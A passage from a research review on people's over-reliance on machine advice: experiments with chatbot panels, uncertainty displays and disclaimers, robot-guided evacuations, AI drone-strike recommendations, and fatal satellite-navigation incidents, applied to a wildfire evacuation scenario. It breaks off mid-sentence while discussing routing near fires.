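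Participants in the income and dating tasks made slightly more accurate decisions with three AI advisers than with one, but five advisers brought no further gain. In the income task, accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. Whether the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often participants in the three-adviser groups kept a correct answer when most or all of the advisers were wrong.

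| Prediction | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Since there were only two possible answers, the dissenting AI always agreed with the participant, and having one answer match their own made people much more willing to stand by their judgment. In groups of five AIs, a single dissenter also made participants significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the three tasks. But when the AIs split three to two, people became less confident, and the advice did not improve their accuracy. A resident who receives such a split may keep asking.

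Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the chance that they are right when they all agree is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%.

If three independent chatbots, each right 70% of the time, split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time. However, three chatbots that read the same outdated web page will agree whether the page is right or wrong, so their shared answer is no more accurate than one chatbot's. The woman in the wildfire case would learn more from a neighbour who can see the other side of the ridge than from a second and third chatbot.

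### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

Developers can try to make people more careful by adding a warning, marking the doubtful parts of an answer or holding back the conclusion. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared all three in an experiment with 400 participants. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then again after reading advice from ChatGPT. One group saw plain advice. Another also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation. A third saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth received the reasoning without the answer.

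Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty: for each word, for each step of the reasoning or for the answer as a whole. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for plain advice first, then the result with the remedy. The figures for the logic and jar tasks cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. In the jar task, people count as accepting the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

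| Remedy | Task | Wrong advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Logic | 56% → 44% | 34% → 29% | Little change |
| Disclaimer | Jars | 61% → 53% | 20% → 26% | Little change |
| Doubtful words highlighted | Logic | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48% | Longer |
| Doubtful words highlighted | Jars | 61% → 58% | 20% → 20% | Longer |
| Answer withheld | Logic | 56% → 37% | 34% → 42% | Much longer |
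| Answer withheld | Jars | 61% → 45% | 20% → 55% | Nearly double |
| Uncertainty by word | Medical | 52% → 57% | 17% → 11% | No significant change |
| Uncertainty by step | Medical | 52% → 52% | 17% → 18% | No significant change |
| Uncertainty of whole answer | Medical | 52% → 55% | 17% → 23% | No significant change |

Many of these differences are not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad, and only in the logic task. Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly reduced accepted errors in that task, but seemingly in part by making people warier of all advice. No remedy in either experiment significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

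Whether such wariness is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right when it and the user disagree. Call that share g. In the logic task, highlighting cut accepted errors by 18 percentage points and raised rejected good advice by 14. If both mistakes are equally bad, it helps only when

18 × (1 − g) > 14 × g,

which means when g is below 56%. For withholding the answer, the limit is about 70%. In the earlier example of a resident in a hurry, the chatbot was right in 73% of disagreements, so either remedy would do her more harm than good. The calculation is also generous to the remedies, because Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong answer to another as accepting an error, even though it cost the participant nothing. But the two mistakes are rarely equal in a fire, so either remedy could still be worthwhile for a message that it is safe to stay.

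In the medical experiment, however, showing uncertainty word by word increased overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Unmarked words may have looked more trustworthy by comparison. The marks can also mislead because they reflect how hard each word was for the model to predict, not whether the claim is true. Showing uncertainty for each step of the reasoning did not increase agreement, but it reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched the web from 34% to 25%. People seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. In an emergency, a resident might likewise study an assistant's confidence scores instead of looking out of the window.

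The disclaimer helped modestly in Bo and colleagues' study, but Skitka found that the word "Verify" beside every recommendation made no difference. Bo and colleagues' participants saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers expect people to learn to ignore a warning that never changes. A regular user may have scrolled past the same disclaimer thousands of times before a fire.

### Asking the user first

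A chatbot can also ask for the user's own judgment before giving advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. It also cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures failed particularly with participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

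Swaroop and colleagues' hurried participants over-relied less when they had answered first. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, however, everyone answered first, and those who saw plain advice still accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Answering first may also make people reject more good advice, because people usually give their own estimates more weight than an adviser's. Forming and entering an answer takes time, and many people dislike having to do it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the measures that most reduced over-reliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

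An assistant could also prompt people to look around by asking questions such as "Can you see flames?" or "Are your neighbours leaving?" The closest experiment suggests that such questions could backfire. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Each participant received three replies from the chatbot, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the reply.

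People who had answered the chatbot's questions accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% of those who had not been asked. They also asked for changes to fewer of the correct replies (24% compared with 39%) and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply instead of 81, not counting the time spent answering the questions. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the replies they reviewed fit their preferences better. But they were also more likely to accept a mistake on a subject the chatbot had asked about (60%) than on one it had not (43%). They felt that the chatbot understood them, and apparently assumed from this that the details were right.

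If the same happens in a fire, an assistant that asks about flames, is told "No, only smoke" and replies "Then you can stay" may be more convincing than one that never asked. The question would still be useful if it led the woman to look out the window and she saw something that changed her mind. What she saw would be evidence about the danger, unlike the preferences in the experiment.

Zheng and colleagues also found that participants who later said they had only suspected something was wrong accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who said they had noticed nothing (92%). Those who said they had noticed the specific mistake accepted it 24% of the time. Participants gave these reports after the researchers had explained the mistakes, so hindsight may have affected their answers. Even so, the results suggest that a prompt should name a particular sign of danger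 instead of telling people to be careful.

### When seconds count

Highlighted words, links and reasoning without a conclusion all require reading or thinking that a person in immediate danger may not have time for. A general disclaimer takes almost no time to read, but regular users may no longer notice it. Asking for the user's judgment first could work if the chatbot does it in one short question. This makes most sense for someone who is still deciding, because someone already on the way to the car should not have to stop and type.

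The quickest remedy is probably for the chatbot to open with its doubt and tie it to something the user can see. It could write, "I'm not sure, because I can't see your street. If there is smoke nearby or your neighbours are leaving, go now." First-person doubt reduced reliance in earlier experiments, and the second sentence tells the user which evidence should override the chatbot. It also gives a hesitant user something to do other than ask another question. That the combination would work is an inference from separate experiments, none of which put people in danger.

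The same hedge could be harmful before a correct instruction to leave. If only 4% of people relied on an uncertain answer about a minor fact, an assistant that opens every reply with "I'm not sure" could keep people in their homes. It would be safer for assistants to hedge mainly when reassuring people and to keep clear warnings short. The exceptions include a chemical leak or a road already cut off by fire, where going outside is more dangerous than staying in and people need to check any advice to leave.

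## Robot guides and robot advisers in simulated emergencies

The experiments on wording asked people to answer questions, not to escape from a building. The nearest evidence on how people choose a way out while a machine advises them comes from studies of robots. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a mock fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

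### The mock fire

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it. The researchers also said that the study was testing how well the robot guided people. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It took 13 participants straight to the conference room. With the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

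Each participant then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

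All 26 participants followed the robot, but only 13 of them had seen it make a mistake. Even if only 79% of people would follow such a robot, all 13 people in a group that size would still follow it about one time in 20. Motherboard reported that 26 of 30 students followed the robot, whereas according to the paper's abstract, all 26 did. The rate would drop to 87% if the other four stayed in the room or chose another exit, but not if the equipment failed for them.

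Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because it pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the marked doorway. Gizmodo noted that participants may have thought the fire was near the other exit and that the robot was therefore sending them to the best one. The main experiment shows that participants deferred to a robot over a familiar route and an exit sign, but it does not show over-reliance.

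The experiment also lacks a baseline without a robot. Alan Wagner, one of the engineers, lists the conditions in his slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, and all of them included a robot. People usually leave a building the way they came in, so the robot probably changed some choices, but the experiment can't show how many people would have avoided the smoke and used the back exit without one.

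### A broken robot and a dark room

The project recruited 42 volunteers, and the researchers used some of them to look for a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. These participants still followed its directions during the simulated fire.

In another test, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

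Only the two who went into the room acted on the wrong advice. The two who waited neither followed the robot nor used a way out they already knew. In a real fire, that delay could also have killed them. The usual measure of over-reliance would be two out of six, which excludes the two who waited.

In a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues wrote that the only way they found to persuade people not to follow a robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. Errors beforehand had made no visible difference.

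### Authority, politeness or disbelief

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure, which people are more inclined to trust when time is short. Wagner added that people seem to think robotic systems know more about the world than they really do. Several participants said they trusted the robot partly because of its "Emergency Guide Robot" sign. Someone who believes the sign could reasonably follow the robot despite its earlier mistake, since a robot that has trouble finding a meeting room may still have a reliable map of the fire exits.

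The researchers also acknowledged possible weaknesses in their experiment. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Most were young students, who may trust technology more than other people do. According to Wagner's slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. The researchers had also told them, minutes before the emergency, that following this robot was part of the task. The two people who stood beside it in the dark-room test may have been waiting for the experiment to end.

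A later study avoided some of these problems. Wagner's slides describe how Booth and colleagues (2017) sent a robot to ask students, who had recently received a security warning, to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse for going in, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, so a wish to complete it can't explain why they let the robot in, though politeness could.

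Some participants in the mock fire may have followed the robot without weighing it against the exit sign. They concentrated on the robot, which was lit up and right in front of them, and few noticed the exit sign. This resembles the attention failures in the cockpit and space-capsule experiments more than a considered decision to trust a machine. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the robot with a lighted arrow for some participants and removing the robot's sign for others. If people followed the arrow just as often, trust in robots would explain little of the result.

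### Why simulated robots lost followers

The unanimous result surprised the researchers partly because, in their earlier simulations, fewer people followed a robot after it made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments in which people tried to find their way out of a maze in two timed rounds. Before each round, they chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, a roundabout one took 90, and a third stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Poor guidance cut self-reported trust by 53%. Trust also correlated closely with the decision to use the robot (0.745, where 1 would mean that exactly the people who trusted it chose it).

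The robot was easier to reject in the maze experiments, where participants were asked outright whether they wanted it, and asked again just after a survey about trusting it. Participants in the mock fire were not asked; the robot was already pointing when the door opened, and anyone who doubted it had to think of an alternative.

The robot's earlier failure was also more relevant in the maze, where it had failed to find one exit and was about to look for another. In the mock fire, the robot had failed to find a meeting room. The dark-room test supports this explanation, because people became much less willing to follow the robot when its mistake concerned the escape route.

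However, it can't account for the whole difference. In other online experiments, a robot also guided participants to a meeting room before an emergency, as in the mock fire, and they were still less likely to follow it if it had made mistakes early on. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may have increased trust in the physical experiment, perhaps because people shift responsibility to the robot when their safety is at stake. The low realism scores count against this explanation. Participants at home also had no researcher nearby and no physical robot to offend, so social pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as fear. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, acknowledge that some of their experiments conflict with their theory of trust.

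A robot can also regain people's trust without becoming more accurate. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot make a mistake in a simulated office and then apologise, promise to do better or give a further reason to trust it. In tests with 319 people, each of these could restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. A chatbot that replies "Sorry, you're right about the bridge. Take the north road instead" is apologising at the point that worked in the study, whether or not it has any information about the north road.

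### A robot against a crowd

Participants in the mock fire had no crowd to follow. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), added a crowd in an online simulation with 480 people, about 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, either directly or with an unnecessary figure-eight detour. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. In half the conditions, computer-controlled figures ran to the left while the robot directed the participant to the right. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

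For some participants, a robot led the way to the exit. Others met the first of three stationary robots, each pointing along the next part of the route. The table shows how many people followed the robots' directions.

| Robot's behaviour | Earlier mistake | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Stood and pointed | No | 27% | 2% |
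| Stood and pointed | Yes | 19% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 points with one. People seem to let a machine's past mistakes influence them mainly when they have someone else to follow. That may be another reason earlier mistakes made no difference in the mock fire. The woman in the wildfire case has neighbours to watch, so a chatbot's past mistakes might matter more to her than to someone alone in a smoky corridor.

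Even the faultless robot persuaded fewer than half of the participants to go against the crowd. In the virtual metro station, at least 85% of people followed a uniformed warden rather than twenty evacuees. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but people do not appear to defer to a virtual robot automatically as they would to a warden.

The percentages are not good estimates of what would happen in a building. When there was no crowd, pointing robots persuaded only about a quarter of online participants, but the robot with pointing arms in the mock fire persuaded everyone.

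No physical trial seems to have tested whether people follow a robot when real people are moving the other way. Nayyar and Wagner left opposing crowds out of their plans for the first physical experiments. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) later set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with physical robots. The robots offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment tested 112 people, alone and in groups, and 95.28% followed. That is 101 out of 106, so the figure apparently leaves out six people. The sample was four times as large as the one in the mock fire, and the result confirms that a physical robot can get nearly everyone to follow it when the alternative is to find their own way.

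People do not always follow a physical robot's guidance. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of only one physical evacuation experiment by another group. That experiment's robot improved evacuation times, but only about 12% of evacuees followed its guidance.

Wagner also reports mixed results when his laboratory repeated its simulations with physical robots. He explains that convincing mock emergencies are hard to create because people react as they would to danger only if they believe in it. Volunteers know they are in an experiment, and word that the fire is fake soon spreads around a university. A more convincing fire might cause someone to panic and get hurt, which limits what an ethics board will approve.

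Virtual reality is a possible compromise. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system for testing whether people follow more humanlike robots more readily and whether they react differently to a fire than to an active shooter. It also proposes repeating the experiments in a real building, which is the comparison most needed, but the studies had just begun.

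### What a robot's message adds

The stationary and moving robots in the crowd experiment gave no reasons for their guidance. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added a message to the condition in which the robot first made a mistake and then offered to lead people away from the crowd. They randomly assigned 240 new participants to one of four messages and used the earlier experiment's figure for the condition without a message.

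| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages produced significantly more following than no message did. When the robot made the claim about the exit, almost as many participants followed it as followed the crowd, although the robot had already taken people on a pointless detour and the two exits were equally far away. Participants couldn't see either exit, so they couldn't check the claim. "Because I am a robot" gives no useful reason to follow, and the small difference between that message and the plain invitation could easily be due to chance.

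A second experiment, with 120 people, compared the short claim about the closest exit with a longer explanation. People given the longer message were told that there was an emergency elsewhere in the building, that the robot knew where it was, and that it could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. The longer message persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short one, and people took about seven and a half seconds longer to get out. A detailed chatbot reply could likewise delay people without being any more persuasive.

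The first message experiment also shows why researchers should record movement. Afterwards, 47% of participants said that they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% had ended up in its corridor. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds, as the recorded tracks in the crowd experiment suggest. A survey that asks people whether they followed a chatbot's advice could similarly overstate the chatbot's influence.

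### Advice on whether to shoot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and other colleagues (2024) tested a robot's influence on a judgment about whether to kill, rather than on the choice of an evacuation route. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire.

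Each time a participant gave a first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the decision. According to UC Merced, where Holbrook works, the researchers had told participants that the AI had limited abilities and could be wrong. The researchers had also shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. Interviews and survey answers suggested that participants took it seriously.

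When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decisions about two-thirds of the time. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about 50% of their final ones were, according to the university's summary. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose that the robot contradicted half of the first answers, and that people gave way two-thirds of the time whether they had been right or wrong. They would keep 70% accuracy when it agreed and fall to

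0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 43%

when it disagreed, for an average of about 57%. Most of the damage therefore needs no further explanation than that people gave way often and had little idea when they should.

The robots' appearance and physical presence made little difference. In the first experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared a humanlike robot in the room with one on a screen and found no effect of physical presence. In the second, which used only virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, but they usually deferred to the machine-like robots as well. When robots agreed with people's first answers, people became more confident in those answers, even though the agreement was random.

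The task left participants unusually dependent on the robot because they couldn't look at the symbol again after it disappeared, and nobody told them whether their final decisions were correct. They also knew that nobody would die. Someone who can go back to the window and check the smoke can better resist a confident contradiction than a participant trying to remember a picture they saw briefly.

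### An adviser with no body

The drone experiments suggest that a chatbot can change someone's judgment without a body, but a body does seem to help in leading people along a route. In the crowd simulation, a robot that led the way attracted nearly three times as many people as robots that stood and pointed, even with no crowd and no earlier mistake. Because a chatbot can describe a route but can't lead the user along it, it will probably have more influence over whether the user leaves than over which corridor they take, unless they have no other directions.

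A chatbot also has no sign on its side stating its purpose. If the sign is why people followed the robot in the mock fire, they should defer less to a general-purpose assistant on a phone. A city that offered the same software as its official emergency assistant would be giving it an equivalent label. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, but argues that nobody should deploy them until the developer has shown that they do no harm. He also advises against letting them hold question-and-answer sessions, a chatbot's main function, during an evacuation because these slow people down.

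The robot was in the corridor with the participants, who could reasonably suppose that it had sensors or a map of the building. People who remember that a chatbot is not at the scene should trust its directions less. But a single unverified sentence about the closest exit raised the share of participants who followed the robot from 12% to 44%, and a chatbot can easily produce such sentences. This finding probably applies to chatbots better than the other robot findings do, because it depends on the message rather than the machine delivering it.

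Chatbots may reach fewer people than the robot in the mock fire, because they normally wait for a question, whereas the robot was directing people as soon as they opened the door. Hoffman and colleagues at Cornell University compared the two approaches with 20 people in a simulated environment. A robot that started the evacuation and pulled towards the exit worked better than one that waited for instructions, at least the first time people faced the emergency. A chatbot that waits for questions can't prompt people to leave if they never ask, although it also can't mislead them.

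The people who did abandon the robot in the mock fire had just seen it point to a dark, obstructed room. Chatbot users may likewise discover that they were given bad directions when they reach a locked door. The woman at the edge of the hill town would get no such sign that "safe to stay" was wrong, because the haze over the ridge looks the same as it did before she asked.

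## Drivers who follow satellite navigation into danger

Unlike the woman waiting at home, a driver who follows bad directions often meets evidence against them on the way. The tarmac ends, a road-closed sign appears, or the headlights show a railway line. Journalists reported such cases long before chatbots existed, so satellite navigation has the longest public record of people following a machine into danger. These drivers were in real danger, which participants in the robot experiments never were, but often nobody knows what the driver saw.

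### What 158 news reports contain

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, carried out the first systematic study of these incidents. They asked police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and two American federal safety agencies for data, and found that no authoritative database existed. They then searched a news archive for English-language stories published from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had 158 separate incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified each incident, leaving a category blank if the article did not give enough information to decide.

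| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side | 7 | 4% |
| Trespass | 5 | 3% |

Fifty-two people died in 44 of the 158 incidents (the text once gives 45, but only 44 fits the total). Another 23 caused serious injuries. More than half caused neither deaths nor serious injuries. In one of these, skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in a town called Plagne, 715 km away.

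The 52 deaths include some in which the driver was distracted by the device rather than following bad directions. The articles mentioned distraction in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

The researchers' counts imply that they identified a technical cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map included the road but had missing or incorrect information about it. That information concerned a physical characteristic such as width or surface in 30 cases and the clearance under a bridge in 17. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020) cites the study as attributing 47 incidents to dangerous recommended routes, which matches the sum of those two figures. Only three of the 64 cases involved a temporary blockage, the kind of hazard that fires and floods create.

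About 78% of the incidents involved people driving outside their home area, excluding the 37% of incidents for which the articles didn't include this information. The true share could be anywhere between about 49% and 86%. Lin and colleagues don't report the overall share of incidents that involved darkness or bad weather, but they found that severe weather and dirt roads were each associated with more strandings than chance would predict. One British family was stuck for four days on an unsealed Australian road that torrential rain had turned to mud.

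Gravel and low bridges are visible, so many of these drivers must have had some evidence against the directions. But the study classified the technology's errors and doesn't report how many drivers saw a warning and carried on. Individual cases show how hard that number would be to establish.

### Cues that drivers ignored and cues they never had

In March 2015, Iftikhar Hussain drove off the ramp to a demolished bridge in East Chicago, Indiana, and his wife Zohra died. The road had been closed since 2009. According to NBC Chicago's *Woman Dies in Fiery Crash After Husband Drives Car Off Bridge*, the sheriff's department said orange barrels, cones, large "Road Closed" signs and concrete barricades marked the closure, and he had apparently driven around them. Police thought he might have been following satellite navigation. If he saw the signs and trusted the device anyway, he made a commission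 error.

Later reports make that less certain. A state transport spokesman told NBC Chicago that someone had moved a barrier before the crash, but he did not know when or how. Hussain sued, claiming that the signs were inadequate and the concrete barriers had gaps, according to the Daily Herald's *Chicago man sues over fatal plunge at destroyed Indiana span*. A gap can look like a way through for local traffic. The cones and signs were still evidence against the route, but perhaps weaker than the sheriff's list suggests.

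Philip Paxson drowned in September 2022 in Hickory, North Carolina, when his car went off the edge of a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. He appears to have had no cue that he could see and understand in time to act on it. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google sued after man drove off collapsed bridge while following map directions* (2023). Paxson was driving through an unfamiliar neighbourhood, and SAN's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions* reports that it was dark and raining. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google Maps directed him over the bridge and that several people had already reported the error. The court filing includes emails from a resident who told Google about the bridge in September 2020, and Google's confirmation that it was reviewing her correction. Google expressed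 sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

Following the map on that road was reasonable. It was over-reliance but not deference, because nothing Paxson could see contradicted the map. A similar case followed in India in November 2024, when three men on their way to a wedding died after their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. Police believed that Google Maps had led the driver there, and India Weekly reported that the bridge had no warning signs. Deccan Herald reported that investigators opened a case against four public works engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official.

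A third kind of driver has a cue but is too tired to use it. Before dawn on 24 February 2015, Jose Alejandro Sanchez-Ramirez turned his truck onto a railway line beside a level crossing in Oxnard, California. He abandoned it there, and a commuter train hit it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, recorded one death and 33 injuries. His phone app did not show the crossing. On the way, he had lost more than four hours to a delay and then been in a minor collision in Los Angeles, according to KTLA, a local television station. The NTSB concluded that he turned by mistake because of acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area. A rested driver might have noticed the rails. People who have been awake all night watching a fire approach may be closer to his condition than to that of participants in a laboratory study.

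The NTSB asked technology and delivery companies to add more than 200,000 railroad crossings to their maps and alert drivers to them. Apple, Google and Microsoft promised to add the data, according to a New York Times article quoted in The Loop's *Apple, Google respond to fatal crash* (2016). More than six years later, the NTSB (2023) was still corresponding about the recommendation with OpenStreetMap US, which supports a map built by volunteers. Drivers have continued to follow GPS directions onto the tracks, as Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) shows.

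In another case from June 2026, a 19-year-old's car crossed the barriers on a central reservation in Bursa, Turkey, around midnight and fell into a stream bed. The headline of Kalaycı (2026), *Navigasyon Hatası Dere Yatağına Uçurdu*, blames a navigation error, but the article presents this only as an allegation. TRT Haber's *Navigasyon yanlış yolu gösterdi, dereye uçtu* reports that the driver lost control of the car, allegedly because the navigation showed the wrong way. Swerving at a late instruction is a different error from deliberately following a route past a barrier, and it is weak evidence of deference.

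### Attention and memory

Lin and colleagues review a simulator study by Kun and colleagues (2009) in which graphical navigation displays distracted people from driving. In real traffic, Jensen and colleagues (2010) found that drivers preferred sound and pictures together, but the combination did not significantly reduce distraction. In another simulator study, Medenica and colleagues (2011) found less distraction with augmented reality, which overlays directions on the driver's view of the road.

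Navigation aids also seem to leave people knowing less about where they are. Gardony and colleagues (2013) found in a laboratory simulation that such aids could impair people's memory of their surroundings and their sense of direction. The title of their paper attributes this to divided attention, which would mean that people failed to take in the route, not that they forgot it later. Leshed and colleagues (2008) observed that drivers using navigation disengaged from their surroundings. Aporta and Higgs (2005) argued that satellite navigation had alienated many Inuit hunters from traditional methods of finding their way.

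These studies did not test whether people would reject a dangerous route, so the link between poor memory and following bad directions is an inference, though a plausible one, especially when something goes wrong. A driver who has followed 20 spoken turns may realise that the track ahead is unsafe but have little idea how to get back without the device. The hotel guest who doubts a chatbot's choice of staircase may likewise have little idea how to get out without the chatbot.

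### Why drivers keep going

One driver in the news archive travelled 48 km on the wrong side of a motorway after following her device's instructions onto the wrong ramp. Another drove 10 km along a railway before a train destroyed his car, though he jumped out in time. One possible explanation is that drivers who have followed a device that far are reluctant to admit the mistake and turn round. This cannot be tested from the news reports, and there are at least two other explanations.

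A navigation screen can seem to confirm a driver's error. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so navigation software usually moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map, a technique called map matching. A car on a railway that runs beside a road may therefore appear to be on the road. Lin and colleagues think this probably played a part in three incidents on railway tracks and a few on divided roads, all in the evening, when drivers had trouble seeing where they were. Checking the screen in such a case gives the driver no independent evidence of the car's position. Chatbot users have a similar problem if they ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" instead of looking outside.

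Drivers can also find a reason for an odd instruction. The family stuck in the Australian mud thought their device had found a significant shortcut. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada, which took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Pujol (2026), in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*, recalls that in November 2023 Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut along a dirt track through the Mojave Desert. Google apologised.

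A driver who expects a shortcut will not be surprised by a rough road, and will take the gravel as a sign that the device has found a clever route rather than as a reason to doubt it. A "Road Closed" sign is harder to reinterpret. This may be why so many stranding stories begin on dirt roads, although dirt roads are also easier to get stuck on.

Earlier correct turns probably encourage this kind of interpretation, since people check a reliable aid less. But most of those turns were on ordinary roads, where the map is good, and the errors occur where it has little information, so a driver who reached the edge of the desert without a wrong turn has learned very little about how well the map covers the desert.

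Drivers are more likely to follow satellite navigation into danger in places they don't know. One woman who drove into a swamp said that she did not know the area, "so I just thought it was okay". Residents escaping a wildfire have the advantage of knowing their own streets, but they lose it if a closure forces them onto roads they have never used.

Lin and colleagues criticise the standard remedy, a notice shown whenever the device starts that tells drivers to pay attention to their surroundings. They suggest that the device should ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a legal road only if the satellite position stays slightly off the mapped road. They also recommend that routing software take account of the weather and the vehicle. For instance, it should not send ordinary cars down dirt roads if 20 cm of rain has fallen in a day.

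Companies have since closed some of the gaps. CCJ's *Google adds large vehicle routing capability for trucking fleets* describes a service that plans routes for particular vehicles and alerts drivers to height and weight limits. The service addresses the kind of hazard involved in the 17 low-clearance incidents, but it doesn't help someone driving a family car on a dirt road.

### Empty roads near a fire

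In December 2017, wildfires closed major roads around Los Angeles, and the police warned drivers about navigation apps. The Los Angeles Times reported that the apps were sending people onto "more open routes", which were streets in burning neighbourhoods. CNET's *California wildfires* (2017) reports that a police spokesman soon softened the warning, saying that drivers could still use the apps but should be careful near the fires. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) noted that the police were not alleging a systematic fault.

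The apps did not need to be faulty to produce this result. They look for quick routes, and a street that everyone has fled is quick. Suppose that a main road takes 50 minutes in heavy traffic and a hillside road takes 25 because its residents have left. Software that ranks routes by

expected travel time + penalty for hazards

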